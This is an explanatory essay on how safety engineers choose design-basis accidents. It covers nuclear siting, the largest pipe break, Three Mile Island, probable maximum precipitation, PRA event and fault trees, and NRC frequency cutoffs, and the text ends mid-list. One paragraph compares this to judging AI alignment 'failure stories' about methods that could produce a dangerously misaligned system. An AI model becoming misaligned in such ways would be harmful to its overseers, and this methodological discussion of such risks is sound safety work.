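# Design-basis and credible-accident criteria: how safety engineers choose the failures a design must withstand, and what they imply for AI failure stories

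## What a design basis is and why designers need one

A design basis is the set of conditions and events that engineers must show a design can withstand. The term belongs mainly to nuclear power, but civil aviation and other industries where failures kill people have rules that serve the same purpose. Designers need such rules because there is no limit to the events that might happen, and engineers can't size equipment for all of them. They have to specify a pump's flow, a wall's height and the hours of fuel for a backup generator, and each of those figures has to come from a particular event.

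*Design Basis Accidents* (Snell and a co-author, 2009), a chapter from a Canadian course on reactor safety, concedes at the outset that no method of listing accidents in advance can guarantee a complete list. It cites the Hindenburg, the Titanic and the 1974 chemical explosion at Flixborough in England, and recommends using more than one method. An analyst can start from the harm, such as the death of a car's driver, and ask what could immediately cause it, then what could immediately cause that, and so on. Or the analyst can start from each component and ask what follows if it breaks, and what follows if the backup breaks too. Together, the two searches produce a long list, which someone then has to sort.

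In a car, collision with another vehicle is the design basis for the seat belts, but carmakers make no particular provision for a driver who goes into a lake. Brakes have two hydraulic cylinders and a mechanical hand brake, while steering has no such backup, because brakes fail more often. These choices don't imply that steering never fails or that cars never end up in lakes.

### The vocabulary

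The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has defined most of the terms. Its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines an accident scenario, or accident sequence, as "a series of events that can lead to undesired consequences". The scenario begins with an initiating event, which "perturbs the steady-state operation of the plant" and could lead to trouble. The glossary gives the example of a parachutist, for whom the initiating event is the jump from the aeroplane. If the main parachute fails and then the reserve fails, the jumper dies. If either parachute opens, the jumper lands safely, so one initiating event can lead to several scenarios.

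Earthquakes are a hazard, and an earthquake of a given strength is a hazard event. The accident scenario starts with the disturbance the earthquake causes inside the plant, not with the earthquake itself. Typically, operators shut the reactor down by hand after a weak earthquake, while a stronger one cuts off electricity from the grid.

US regulations define design bases as the functions that each structure, system or component must perform, and the values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design", such as a pressure or a flow rate. This definition is set out in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association. Engineers may take the values from accepted good practice, or derive them by working out the effects of a postulated accident, for example to decide how thick a wall must be.

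The NRC's online glossary defines a *design-basis accident* as one "that a nuclear facility must be designed and built to withstand", with everything needed to protect public health and safety still working. The standard example is a complete break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Regulators choose accidents like this to bound the credible ones, because a plant that can cope with the largest break should cope with smaller ones.

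The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses that term for accidents that could happen but that designers did not fully take into account, since they thought them too improbable. The term does not indicate how much damage the accident would do. A beyond-design-basis accident may leave the reactor core (the part that holds the fuel) without significant damage. If it does damage the core significantly, the NRC calls it a severe accident. Plants tend to be stronger than their design basis requires. The containment, the steel or concrete building around a reactor, must stay intact under the pressures of the design-basis accidents, and engineers predict that it would fail only at pressures well above those.

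### Risk as three questions

To choose among scenarios, an engineer needs some account of what makes one matter more than another. The account that the NRC and much of the engineering profession use comes from two risk analysts, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario fills one row of a table, with a description *s*, a likelihood *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, or in symbols

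R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}.

The analyst can sort the rows from most to least damage and keep a running total of their likelihoods. The totals form a curve that gives, for any amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

Many engineers use a shorter definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in an engineering textbook, gives both definitions. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter one misleading. An accident that kills one person every ten years and another that kills a thousand people every 10,000 years both average 0.1 deaths a year, so the multiplication makes them equal. But the first will happen several times in the life of a plant and the second probably never will, so a designer would deal with them differently.

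The table can list only some of the infinitely many possible scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of accident risks at nuclear plants, had already raised this problem, arguing that readers should worry about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list could never be complete, but they denied that this counted against reactors in particular, because whatever society does instead of building reactors also has unlisted scenarios. They added a row called "other" to the table and proposed estimating its likelihood with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The available evidence always includes the fact that no scenario in the "other" row has happened yet, since any that had happened would be listed separately.

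That evidence is weak for rare accidents, where it matters most. Suppose that a type of reactor has run for 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor for one calendar year) without any unforeseen accident. If such accidents happen once in 10,000 reactor-years on average, there was still about a 90% chance of seeing none, so the record barely helps distinguish that rate from one in a million. Designers have a further problem, because an "other" row with a likelihood in it can help a government decide whether to build reactors at all, but they can't use it to decide how large to make the pump. Engineers need a description of an accident to design against it, so they work from a list of named accidents even when they know that the list is incomplete.

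### Frequency and probability

Kaplan and Garrick's second question, "How likely is it?", can be answered with a frequency or a probability, which people often confuse. The NRC uses "frequency" to mean the expected number of occurrences per unit of time, normally a reactor-year for reactors. A probability has no unit and lies between 0 and 1. Initiating events, such as pipe breaks, have frequencies because they occur at some rate per year. Safety systems that stand idle until something goes wrong have a probability of failure per demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when the plant needs it.

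An early Canadian calculation shows how the two fit together. In 1959 Ernest Siddall, of the Chalk River nuclear laboratories in Ontario, proposed design targets that *Design Basis Accidents* reproduces. Loss of cooling water should happen no more than once in 50 years, and the shutdown system should be unavailable no more than once in 500 tries. Multiplying the rate by the chance gives the rate at which both happen together:

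1/50 per year × 1/500 per demand = 1/25,000 per year.

So a reactor that met both targets would lose its coolant and fail to shut down about once in 25,000 reactor-years. Multiplying two yearly rates would give a figure "per year squared", which is not a meaningful frequency.

The calculation is right only if the two failures are independent. If one pipe break in ten also cut the cables that trigger the shutdown, the two failures would occur together about once in 500 years, some fifty times as often as the target, though each system might still look as reliable as before when assessed alone. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is why Canadian designers took such care to keep safety systems physically separate from the equipment that runs the plant.

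Kaplan and Garrick define frequency and probability differently. For them, a frequency is the measurable outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability is a degree of belief. An analyst can therefore have a probability about a frequency, such as 90% confidence that pipes of a certain kind break less than once in 50 years. Figures such as "once in 10,000 years" nearly always need a confidence level too, but often appear without one.

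### What a cutoff accepts

Suppose that a town builds a seawall to hold back the 1-in-1,000-year flood and means to use it for 40 years. Engineers call the 1,000 years the return period, which TU Delft's *Return Period & Design Life* defines as one divided by the probability of failure in a single year. The wall therefore has a 0.1% chance each year of meeting a flood larger than the one its builders planned for. Ventura County Public Works' *flood stats commonly asked questions*, from a local government in California, gives the formula for the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years, where *T* is the return period:

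1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039.

A wall built for the 1-in-1,000-year flood has about a 4% chance of facing a larger flood within 40 years. A country with 100 such walls on unconnected stretches of coast should expect about four of them to face one in that time, though a resident may take "1-in-1,000-year" to mean a thousand dry years. If the town had built for the 1-in-100-year flood, the chance would be 33%. For the 1-in-10,000-year flood it would be 0.4%, but the wall would have to be higher.

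The town accepts this 4% chance when it chooses its cutoff. The figure is right only if the years are independent, the sea is not rising, and somebody has estimated the 1,000-year flood correctly from records that probably cover a much shorter time. It also leaves out Kaplan and Garrick's third question, about consequences. The chance is 4% whether the land behind the wall holds a car park or a hospital, and whether the flood laps over the top or carries the wall away.

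### Three decisions

People who argue over whether a scenario "counts" may be arguing about whether it could happen, whether the design must withstand it, or whether anyone must prepare for it at all. These are separate questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the others.

A scenario can happen only if some mechanism leads from its start to the harm. Snell and a co-author criticize an early US study, WASH-740, for assuming that about half of a reactor's radioactive fission products would escape into the open air with no containment in the way. They compare this to the worst conceivable accident in a backyard swimming pool, which holds enough water to drown hundreds of people but has no credible mechanism for delivering the right amount to each of them. It is fair to ask for a mechanism in any scenario, but calling a scenario "not credible" is ambiguous.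 It can mean that no mechanism exists, or that one exists and seems very unlikely to operate.

Whether a design must withstand a scenario is a choice, and cost affects it. Most reactors could not survive the sudden rupture of the pressure vessel, the thick steel tank around the core. In a common type of reactor, it would destroy the fuel, the cooling circuit and the containment almost at once. Designers leave the rupture out of the accidents that the plant must survive, and rely on careful manufacture and ultrasonic inspection to make it extremely rare. But the designers of a Russian reactor for district heating did provide for it, by putting the vessel inside a second "guard" vessel. This would be prohibitively expensive on a large power reactor, so cost explains at least part of the difference in treatment.

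People can still prepare for an accident that the design need not withstand. Analysts may study it, operators may train for it, and local authorities may plan an evacuation. The NRC has analysts examine beyond-design-basis sequences to learn what a design is capable of. But preparation has to stop somewhere, and it can be hard to tell where. One entry in the NRC's glossary gives aircraft impact as an event outside the design basis that analysts can still study. Another lists it with meteor strikes as an event so rare that analysts generally leave it out.

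An engineer who calls an accident "beyond the design basis" means that it is not one of the accidents the design was chosen to withstand. This doesn't imply that the accident can't happen or that nobody needs a plan for it.

### Four positions

Engineers disagree about how to make these decisions, and most of the disagreement lies between four positions:

- Design for the worst accident that reviewers judge could believably happen (early reactor licensing called it the maximum credible accident), and treat survival of that accident as protection against the milder ones.
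- Estimate how often each scenario would occur and how much harm it would do, chiefly by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that lists accident sequences and puts numbers on them, and set cutoffs that decide which ones the design must withstand.
- Keep a design basis, but also require equipment, plans and training for accidents outside it, since the list or the estimates behind it may be wrong.
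- Start from the hazard and the ways in which people or machines could lose control of it, and include a scenario on those grounds however unlikely it seems.

The NRC's glossary names two of these outlooks using terms from a debate about defence in depth, the practice of putting several independent layers of protection between a fault and the public. A "structuralist" designs against the worst credible accidents, while a "rationalist" uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to find where the layers are weak and how far to trust the results. The structuralist approach doesn't require failure rates, but people have to agree on which accidents are credible. PRA produces a number they can debate, though the model behind it may leave something out.

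People who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, face a similar choice when they judge failure stories. A failure story is a step-by-step account of how a proposed alignment method could produce a dangerously misaligned system. An imaginative critic can always supply another one, so probably no method would pass if it had to withstand every story. Requiring a method to withstand only the likely stories means that someone must estimate how likely each one is, usually with no record of past failures to count. A researcher who dismisses a story as far-fetched may mean that its steps could not happen, that the method need not withstand them, or that nobody should spend effort on the case, and each of those claims needs a different argument.

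## Designing for the worst accident judged credible

When American utilities began applying to build nuclear power plants in the 1950s, nobody had run enough reactors to know how often one would fail badly. In WASH-740, the early US study of reactor accidents, some experts declined to estimate the chance of a major accident because they thought the number would be meaningless. Others gave numbers but admitted the same uncertainty. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, still had to approve or reject each plant.

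The AEC's reviewers settled on a method that needs no failure rates. They chose one very severe accident, made pessimistic assumptions about it, and asked whether the plant and its site would keep the public's radiation dose below a limit. This is reasonable because engineers who can't agree whether a large pipe will break once in a thousand years or once in a million can still agree that a complete break is about the worst way it can fail. The requirement is also pass-or-fail, and an applicant can't escape it by arguing that the accident is improbable. *Design Basis Accidents* describes this approach as an order to the designer to provide protection, using prescribed assumptions, whether or not the accident seems likely.

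Equipment built for one severe accident also helps in milder ones, including accidents that nobody listed. The method also works early in a project, when the utility has to choose a site but hasn't settled the design details.

### The maximum credible accident

*Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), which engineers usually call TID-14844, set out the reasoning for the AEC. Reviewers first identify the foreseeable types of accident at a plant, then postulate a "maximum credible accident" at least as hazardous as "any other accident considered credible during the lifetime of the facility". For water-cooled reactors, this was usually the complete rupture of a major coolant pipe, after which the water flashes to steam, the fuel melts, and some of the radioactive fission products escape into the reactor building.

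At first each applicant worked out its own version. Parillo (2019), in *Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*, quotes a complaint that the AEC's director of licensing made in 1959. Applicants' estimates of the size of the accident varied widely, and so did their methods of calculating doses. The director blamed differences in engineering judgment more than differences between plants. (Parillo is an NRC engineer, but he filed the petition as a private individual who wanted the dose limits changed.)

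The AEC responded by fixing the limits. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), which became Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100), an applicant had to assume a major release from the core and work out three distances:

- The exclusion area, which the plant's owner controls, had to be large enough that a person at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. (The rem is an older unit of radiation dose, and 100 rem make one sievert.)
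- The low population zone around it had to be large enough that a person at its outer edge would stay within the same limits for as long as the radioactive cloud took to pass.
- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of that zone.

The 25 rem figure matched an emergency dose that the radiation-protection advice of the time allowed a worker to receive once in a lifetime without its counting on his record. The Atomic Energy Commission called this figure and the 300 rem thyroid figure reference values for evaluating sites, and denied that either was an acceptable emergency dose for the public. According to Parillo, the 300 rem figure was somewhat arbitrary, since the standards of the day implied a thyroid limit of 150 rem.

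TID-14844 contains the sample calculation. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that the accident would release into the building all of the core's noble gases (such as xenon), half of its halogens (chiefly iodine) and 1% of its solids. Half of the iodine would then stick to surfaces indoors. The building would leak 0.1% of its contents a day. In two hours, which is a twelfth of a day, the fraction of the core's iodine to reach the open air would be, ignoring radioactive decay,

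0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 1/12 ≈ 0.00002,

or about one part in 48,000. From a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 520 curies of iodine-131, the isotope that contributes most to the thyroid dose. With the other iodine isotopes added, and the weather that the report assumes, the thyroid dose comes to 300 rem at about 1.1 kilometres from the reactor.

Most of the assumptions were pessimistic. The calculation ignored water sprays and filters, which could have cut the iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000. It also assumed that the wind never shifted and that the weather kept the cloud concentrated. But it assumed, optimistically, that the containment stayed intact. If the containment failed at the outset, the consequences would increase by "many orders of magnitude". DiNunno and colleagues also acknowledged that the release into the building could in theory be up to six times as large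 as they had assumed. So the maximum credible accident, a melted core inside an intact containment, was not the worst accident they could imagine, although they thought a core melt extremely unlikely.

The AEC made some provision for worse accidents. In a 1961 draft of the rule, which Parillo reproduces, it wanted to ensure that even an accident "not normally considered credible" would not kill a "catastrophic" number of people. Several commenters objected to the wording, and the AEC dropped it. But it kept the minimum distance to the nearest large town, partly because accidents worse than the usual upper limit were conceivable and it might be impossible to protect a city in time. Distance reduces the dose from almost any release, including one that reviewers have judged not credible.

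### The largest pipe break

The siting calculation starts from melted fuel. The designers of the emergency cooling system have to show that the same pipe break would not melt the fuel in the first place. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, the standard analysis runs as follows:

1. The largest pipe in the cooling circuit breaks right through, and water pours out of both ends. The pressure collapses within seconds and much of the remaining water turns to steam.
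2. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel goes on producing heat, at first about 6% of full power.
3. The plant loses electricity from the grid, so the emergency pumps have to wait for diesel generators on the site to start.
4. One further component fails. The analyst picks whichever failure does the most harm, often a diesel generator that doesn't start, which can disable half of the pumps.
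5. The remaining equipment has to refill the reactor vessel and cover the fuel before the fuel gets too hot.

The lost grid supply and the further failure come from Criterion 35 of the General Design Criteria, a set of engineering principles that the AEC issued in 1971. In a draft guide, the NRC says the criterion requires removing enough heat to prevent any fuel damage that could interfere with further cooling. Designers must show that the cooling system can do this with the grid unavailable and any one component out of action. The second condition is called the single-failure criterion, and in practice it means that plants have at least two of every important component.

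The single-failure criterion, like the maximum credible accident, replaces an estimate of likelihood with a simple test, and the test can give odd results. Suppose one design relies on two independent pumps, each of which fails to start one time in ten. Both will fail together one time in a hundred, yet the design passes because either pump alone can do the job. A design with a single pump that fails one time in 10,000 does not pass, even though it fails a hundred times less often. Engineers who defend the criterion can reply that in 1971 nobody could have proved that a pump fails only one time in 10,000, but it was easy to check how many pumps a design had.

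The limits on the fuel concern its cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium pellets. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂.

The reaction turns metal into brittle oxide, releases hydrogen that can burn or explode, and gives off heat, which speeds the reaction up. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* therefore limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). The oxidized layer may not exceed 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it. A plant owner who finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50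 °F must report it within 30 days.

The same regulation requires analysts to calculate the effects of pipe breaks of several sizes and in several places, enough to be sure of including the most severe. The regulators therefore left open whether the largest break would give the hottest fuel, but they assumed that the worst case was one of these breaks, with the safety systems working as designed apart from one failure.

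### Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American commercial reactor began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit. As designed, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, leaving a hole a few centimetres across in a circuit whose largest pipes were nearly a metre wide. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

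Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. But the operators judged how full the circuit was by the level in one tank, the pressurizer. The leak was at the top of that tank, so the level there rose while the rest of the circuit lost water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling, so they cut back the pumps.

In the timeline of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)*, the leak began 13 seconds into the accident and the core stayed cool until the 101st minute. By then the operators had turned off the main coolant pumps, and the top of the fuel came out of the water. The cladding reacted with steam and the core began to melt. It took more than two hours for anyone to close a second valve and stop the leak. About half of the core eventually melted.

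The plant's emergency cooling could have dealt with the leak easily, and if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would probably have survived. To that extent, the designers were right that a plant built for the largest break can survive a small one. Their mistake was to rank accidents by how they start, when the damage also depends on how much cooling the core receives afterwards. They had shown that the damage from a large break was tolerable with half the pumps working. If a smaller break does less damage with the same cooling, then a small break with half the pumps working is tolerable too. But neither result covers a small break with almost no cooling, which is what happened.

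The size of the break also affects how much cooling the core is likely to get. After a large break, the pressure collapses, automatic systems flood the core, and the operators have very little to decide in the first minutes. After a small one, the pressure stays too high for the large low-pressure pumps, which supply much of the water after a large break, to inject any. The instruments can mislead the operators, whose actions over the next few hours can make the accident worse. Small leaks are also more common than large breaks, and the Reactor Safety Study had already identified them in 1975 as a larger contributor to the risk. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at a similar plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps, though they found the leak in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer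 instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

Supporters of the bounding approach can point out that the containment held. A melted core inside an intact building is roughly the accident that DiNunno and colleagues had postulated, and the public received very little radiation. Their method gives about 1,400 curies of iodine-131 in the first two hours for a reactor of that size, while investigators estimated that about 15 curies escaped in all. Much of the radioactivity left by a route the calculation did not cover, in water that flowed through pipes to a neighbouring building, but the release was still far below the calculated figure. Because designers assumed a melted core, they could make the containment strong without foreseeing how the core would melt. The cooling analysis depended much more on foreseeing the sequence of events, and the cooling failed.

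Regulators can add the missing cases to the list, such as small leaks, stuck valves and operators who misread a gauge, and they did a good deal of this after 1979. Doing so means accepting that designing for one severe accident does not cover the others. It also means deciding again where the list should stop, which the maximum credible accident was supposed to settle.

### The largest possible rainstorm

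Similarly, American regulators have commonly required a dam to survive the flood from the *probable maximum precipitation* if its failure would kill people downstream. This is traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. The estimate has no probability attached, despite its name. Meteorologists take the largest storms on record in a region, move them on paper to the dam's river basin, and scale up the rainfall to match the most moisture the air there could hold. If a storm dropped 10 inches of rain from air that held two-thirds of the maximum, they would count it as 15 inches. The estimate has to cover the largest of these adjusted storms.

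This spares engineers from estimating how often extreme floods occur, but it assumes that rainfall has an upper limit and that a short record of storms can reveal it. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (US National Academies, 2024) proposes dropping that assumption and redefining the figure as a depth of rain with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded in a specified climate. Under the old definition, two dams could both meet the standard even if storms larger than the design figure occurred once in 10,000 years at one and once in a million years at the other, perhaps only because one region's records happened to include an exceptionally rare storm. The new definition would reveal that difference, but engineers could no longer claim to have covered the worst case, and someone would have to choose the probability.

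Dams can also fail the way Three Mile Island did. In February 2017 the main spillway of Oroville Dam in California broke up while carrying far less water than it was designed to carry, and officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave their homes. The spillway's capacity for an enormous flood did not ensure that its concrete and the rock beneath it would withstand a moderate one.

### Who decides what is credible

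In the American system, the applicant proposed the accident, and the AEC's licensing staff and an advisory committee of experts accepted it or asked for more. Their standard came partly from what the AEC had already approved. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that their method gave distances "roughly reflecting current siting practices", and Parillo notes that it did not conflict with the AEC's earlier siting decisions. Fitting the method to existing sites was a sensible way to make decisions consistent, but it also meant the method was unlikely to show that those sites were too close to people.

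Deciding which accidents are "credible" also involves judging their likelihood, even if no one states a number. The sudden rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel would be far worse than any pipe break, yet the maximum credible accident was the pipe break. Analysts have defended leaving out vessel rupture by estimating that vessels rupture less than once in a million years, or even once in a hundred million. According to *Design Basis Accidents*, experience can't support such figures directly, and the most one can say is that the frequency is "low enough". That may well be true, but it is still a judgment about frequency, which the method was meant to leave out.

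Different countries have reached different judgments, often because of their own accidents. In 1952 a complicated shutdown system contributed to an accident that damaged the core of NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River in Ontario. Canadian designers have since had to analyse every accident as though one shutdown system had failed completely, although the shutdown systems in Canada's power reactors are nothing like the one at NRX. Designers of American-style light-water reactors combine a failed shutdown only with fairly common faults. But until recently they had to build the containment for a prescribed release from the core, while Canadian designers could calculate the release from each accident. Part of the difference comes from physics, since light-water reactors have strong natural feedback that reduces their power, and much of the rest comes from history.

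The reviewers may also have an interest in the answer. The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In the early 1970s, tests and computer models at its own laboratories suggested that emergency cooling might not always work, although experts disputed the results. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, an official history, recounts the hearings that followed in 1973. Critics charged that the AEC's promotional role had interfered with its research, and the press reported that it had harassed employees who argued for stricter standards. The hearings led to cooling criteria strict enough that some manufacturers significantly changed their fuel and one utility closed an old plant. But outsiders first had to force the dispute into public view, and it contributed to Congress's decision to break up the AEC.

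The NRC is trying to make the judgment less subjective. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, in response to a presidential order that called for "determinate, data-backed thresholds" and a focus on "credible, realistic risks". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the licensing regulations and remove some of the detailed references to loss-of-coolant accidents. Applicants could also propose alternatives to fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. If the thresholds are frequencies, reviewers will need failure data that their predecessors in the 1950s lacked and that they may also lack for a new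 type of reactor.

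## Setting cutoffs by frequency and severity

Reviewers who call an accident "not credible" are already judging how likely it is, so engineers who favour frequency cutoffs want them to write that estimate down as a number. If a reviewer writes "less than once in a million years", colleagues can ask for the evidence, and two reviewers who disagree can see whether their estimates differ by a factor of two or a thousand.

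These engineers also object to using the same cutoff between credible and incredible for every accident. A small spill of radioactive water from a plant once in a few decades may be tolerable, but an accident that would force a city to evacuate ought to be far rarer. So the worse the outcome, the lower the cutoff frequency should be.

### Farmer's line

F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a rule of this kind in a 1967 conference paper, *Siting Criteria*. He saw no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. An accident that reviewers dismiss may need only a few ordinary faults at once, such as a worn valve and an inaccurate gauge, while one they accept as credible may be extremely unlikely. He wanted designers to assess the whole range of accidents.

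Farmer drew a graph with the amount of iodine-131 released along the bottom and the frequency of the release up the side, both on logarithmic scales, and put a sloping line across it. An accident above the line happens too often for the harm it does, so the designer has to change something. Most of the line has a slope of −1.5, which means that the permitted frequency *f* falls with the size of the release *C* as

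f ∝ C^(−1.5).

Suppose Farmer's line, which has a slope of −1.5, allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years. It then allows 10,000 curies once in about 32,000 years and 100,000 curies once in a million years. With a slope of −1, a release ten times as large would only have to be ten times rarer, so the average release would be one curie a year everywhere along the line. With Farmer's slope, the average falls to a tenth of a curie a year for the largest of the three releases. He was therefore stricter about large accidents than probability multiplied by consequence would require. Measurement can't show that −1.5 is the right slope, because the slope expresses how much worse people think one large accident is than many small ones.

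The designer can bring an accident below the line by making it less harmful or by making it rarer. Making it rarer did not count under the maximum credible accident approach. The NRC's draft siting guidance from 2026 would apply the same principle to parts of a plant, requiring equipment whose failure does more harm to withstand rarer events.

### The Reactor Safety Study

To use such a line, an analyst needs frequencies for accidents that have never happened. Analysts usually estimate these by breaking each accident into smaller events that have happened often enough to count, such as a pump failing to start or a valve sticking, and then combining the counts.

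The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, was the first to do this for whole nuclear plants on a large scale. The AEC commissioned it, and Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. His team examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used the results to estimate the risk from 100 reactors. The method had four steps:

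1. List the initiating events, such as pipe breaks and losses of grid power, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. For each one, draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.
3. For each safety system, draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure of the system and works down to the faults in components, or the human mistakes, that could cause it.
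4. For each sequence that melts the core, calculate how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would take it and how many people it would harm.

Fault trees came from the missile industry, where engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s. Rasmussen's team had little operating experience from which to estimate frequencies, but the record has grown since. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) uses reports of unplanned shutdowns at US plants from 1988 to 2022. These reports are good evidence about faults that occur every few years, but much weaker evidence about the largest pipe breaks, because none has occurred.

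Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, more often than many engineers had supposed, but that most meltdowns would harm few people outside the plant. Smaller leaks, equipment failures during ordinary shutdowns and operator mistakes accounted for most of the estimated meltdown frequency. The largest pipe breaks, on which the AEC's reviewers had concentrated, accounted for only a small part.

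The study also identified a possible accident at Surry that the standard list had missed. The emergency cooling system had low-pressure pipes that ran outside the containment, and valves in series kept the reactor's high-pressure water out of them. If the valves failed, the water would burst the pipes. The reactor would lose its coolant outside the containment, where the emergency pumps could not recirculate it, and fission products from the damaged fuel would escape by the same route, however strong the containment was. Regular testing would catch one failed valve while the other still held, so the problem was easy to fix once someone had found it.

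This is a strong argument for the method. An analyst drawing an event tree has to work out where the water goes and what the next system needs in order to work, whereas a reviewer looking for the worst pipe break ranks pipes by size. Small leaks and operators' mistakes caused the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. Reviewers found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers, but they endorsed event trees and fault trees as tools.

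### A small event tree

Suppose that a reactor's cooling circuit springs a small leak once in 200 reactor-years. High-pressure pumps should start automatically and replace the water. If they don't, the operators can lower the pressure so that a separate low-pressure system can supply the water instead. The core suffers damage only if both systems fail. Say that the high-pressure system fails once in 1,000 demands and the low-pressure system once in 100. (These figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.) If the two failures are independent, the tree has three paths:

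| High-pressure system | Low-pressure system | Calculation | Frequency | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 1/200 × 0.999 | About once in 200 years | Safe |
| Fails | Works | 1/200 × 0.001 × 0.99 | About once in 200,000 years | Safe |
| Fails | Fails | 1/200 × 0.001 × 0.01 | Once in 20 million years | Damaged |

A fault tree supplies the figure for the high-pressure system. The system has two pumps and two supply valves, and it needs one of each. Every pump and every valve fails once in 50 demands. Both pumps therefore fail together once in 2,500 demands, or 0.0004, and so do both valves. There is also a chance of 1 in 5,000, or 0.0002, that a technician has set the sensors wrongly, so that the pumps never receive the signal to start. Any of these is enough to stop the system:

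0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0002 = 0.001.

Analysts say that the two pumps meet at an "AND gate", where the chances multiply, and that the three causes meet at an "OR gate", where they add. (Adding slightly overstates the total, because two causes could occur together, but the error is negligible when the chances are this small.)

Now suppose that the same technician sets the sensors for both systems with the same faulty test gauge. The error still happens once in 5,000 demands, but it now disables both systems together. Apart from that error, the high-pressure system fails with a chance of 0.0008 and the low-pressure system with a chance of 0.0098. The chance that both fail becomes

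0.0002 + (0.0008 × 0.0098) ≈ 0.00021.

If a leak occurs once in 200 years, core damage now occurs about once in 960,000 reactor-years, 21 times as often as before. An inspector would notice no change by testing each system separately or by checking that it still works after losing any single pump or valve.

The plant's owner can also use the calculation to decide what to fix. The shared gauge accounts for about 96% of the core damage, so adding a second gauge, which costs very little, would make a large difference, whereas a third pump would make almost none. Defenders of PRA often value this kind of result more than the total, because it compares contributors within one model and can hold even when the absolute figures are well off. The comparison still covers only the failures that someone thought to include, such as the gauge's.

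### Cutoffs for nuclear plants

In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical goals for the risk that a nuclear plant may add to its neighbours. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At American death rates, these limits are about one in two million and one in 500,000 a year.

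It is hard to show directly that a plant meets such goals, because the result depends on the weather and on how quickly people leave. So the NRC also uses simpler benchmarks. The best known is a core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Another is no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years for large releases that begin before people nearby can get away. The core damage benchmark covers all accident sequences combined, so a country with 100 reactors that all exactly met it would average about one damaged core a century. The NRC treats these figures as aids to judgment, and a plant that exceeds one does not automatically lose its licence.

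A total tells a designer whether the plant as a whole is safe enough, but not which accidents each piece of equipment has to withstand. NEI 18-04, an industry guide of 2019 that the NRC endorsed the following year for new types of reactor, sorts accident sequences into bands for this purpose. It counts by the plant-year, because one plant may contain several small reactors:

- Sequences expected once in 100 plant-years or more often are *anticipated operational occurrences*. An operator would expect to meet some of them during the life of the plant.
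- Those between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years are *design-basis events*. Designers derive the design-basis accidents from them by assuming that only the equipment built to the strictest standards works.
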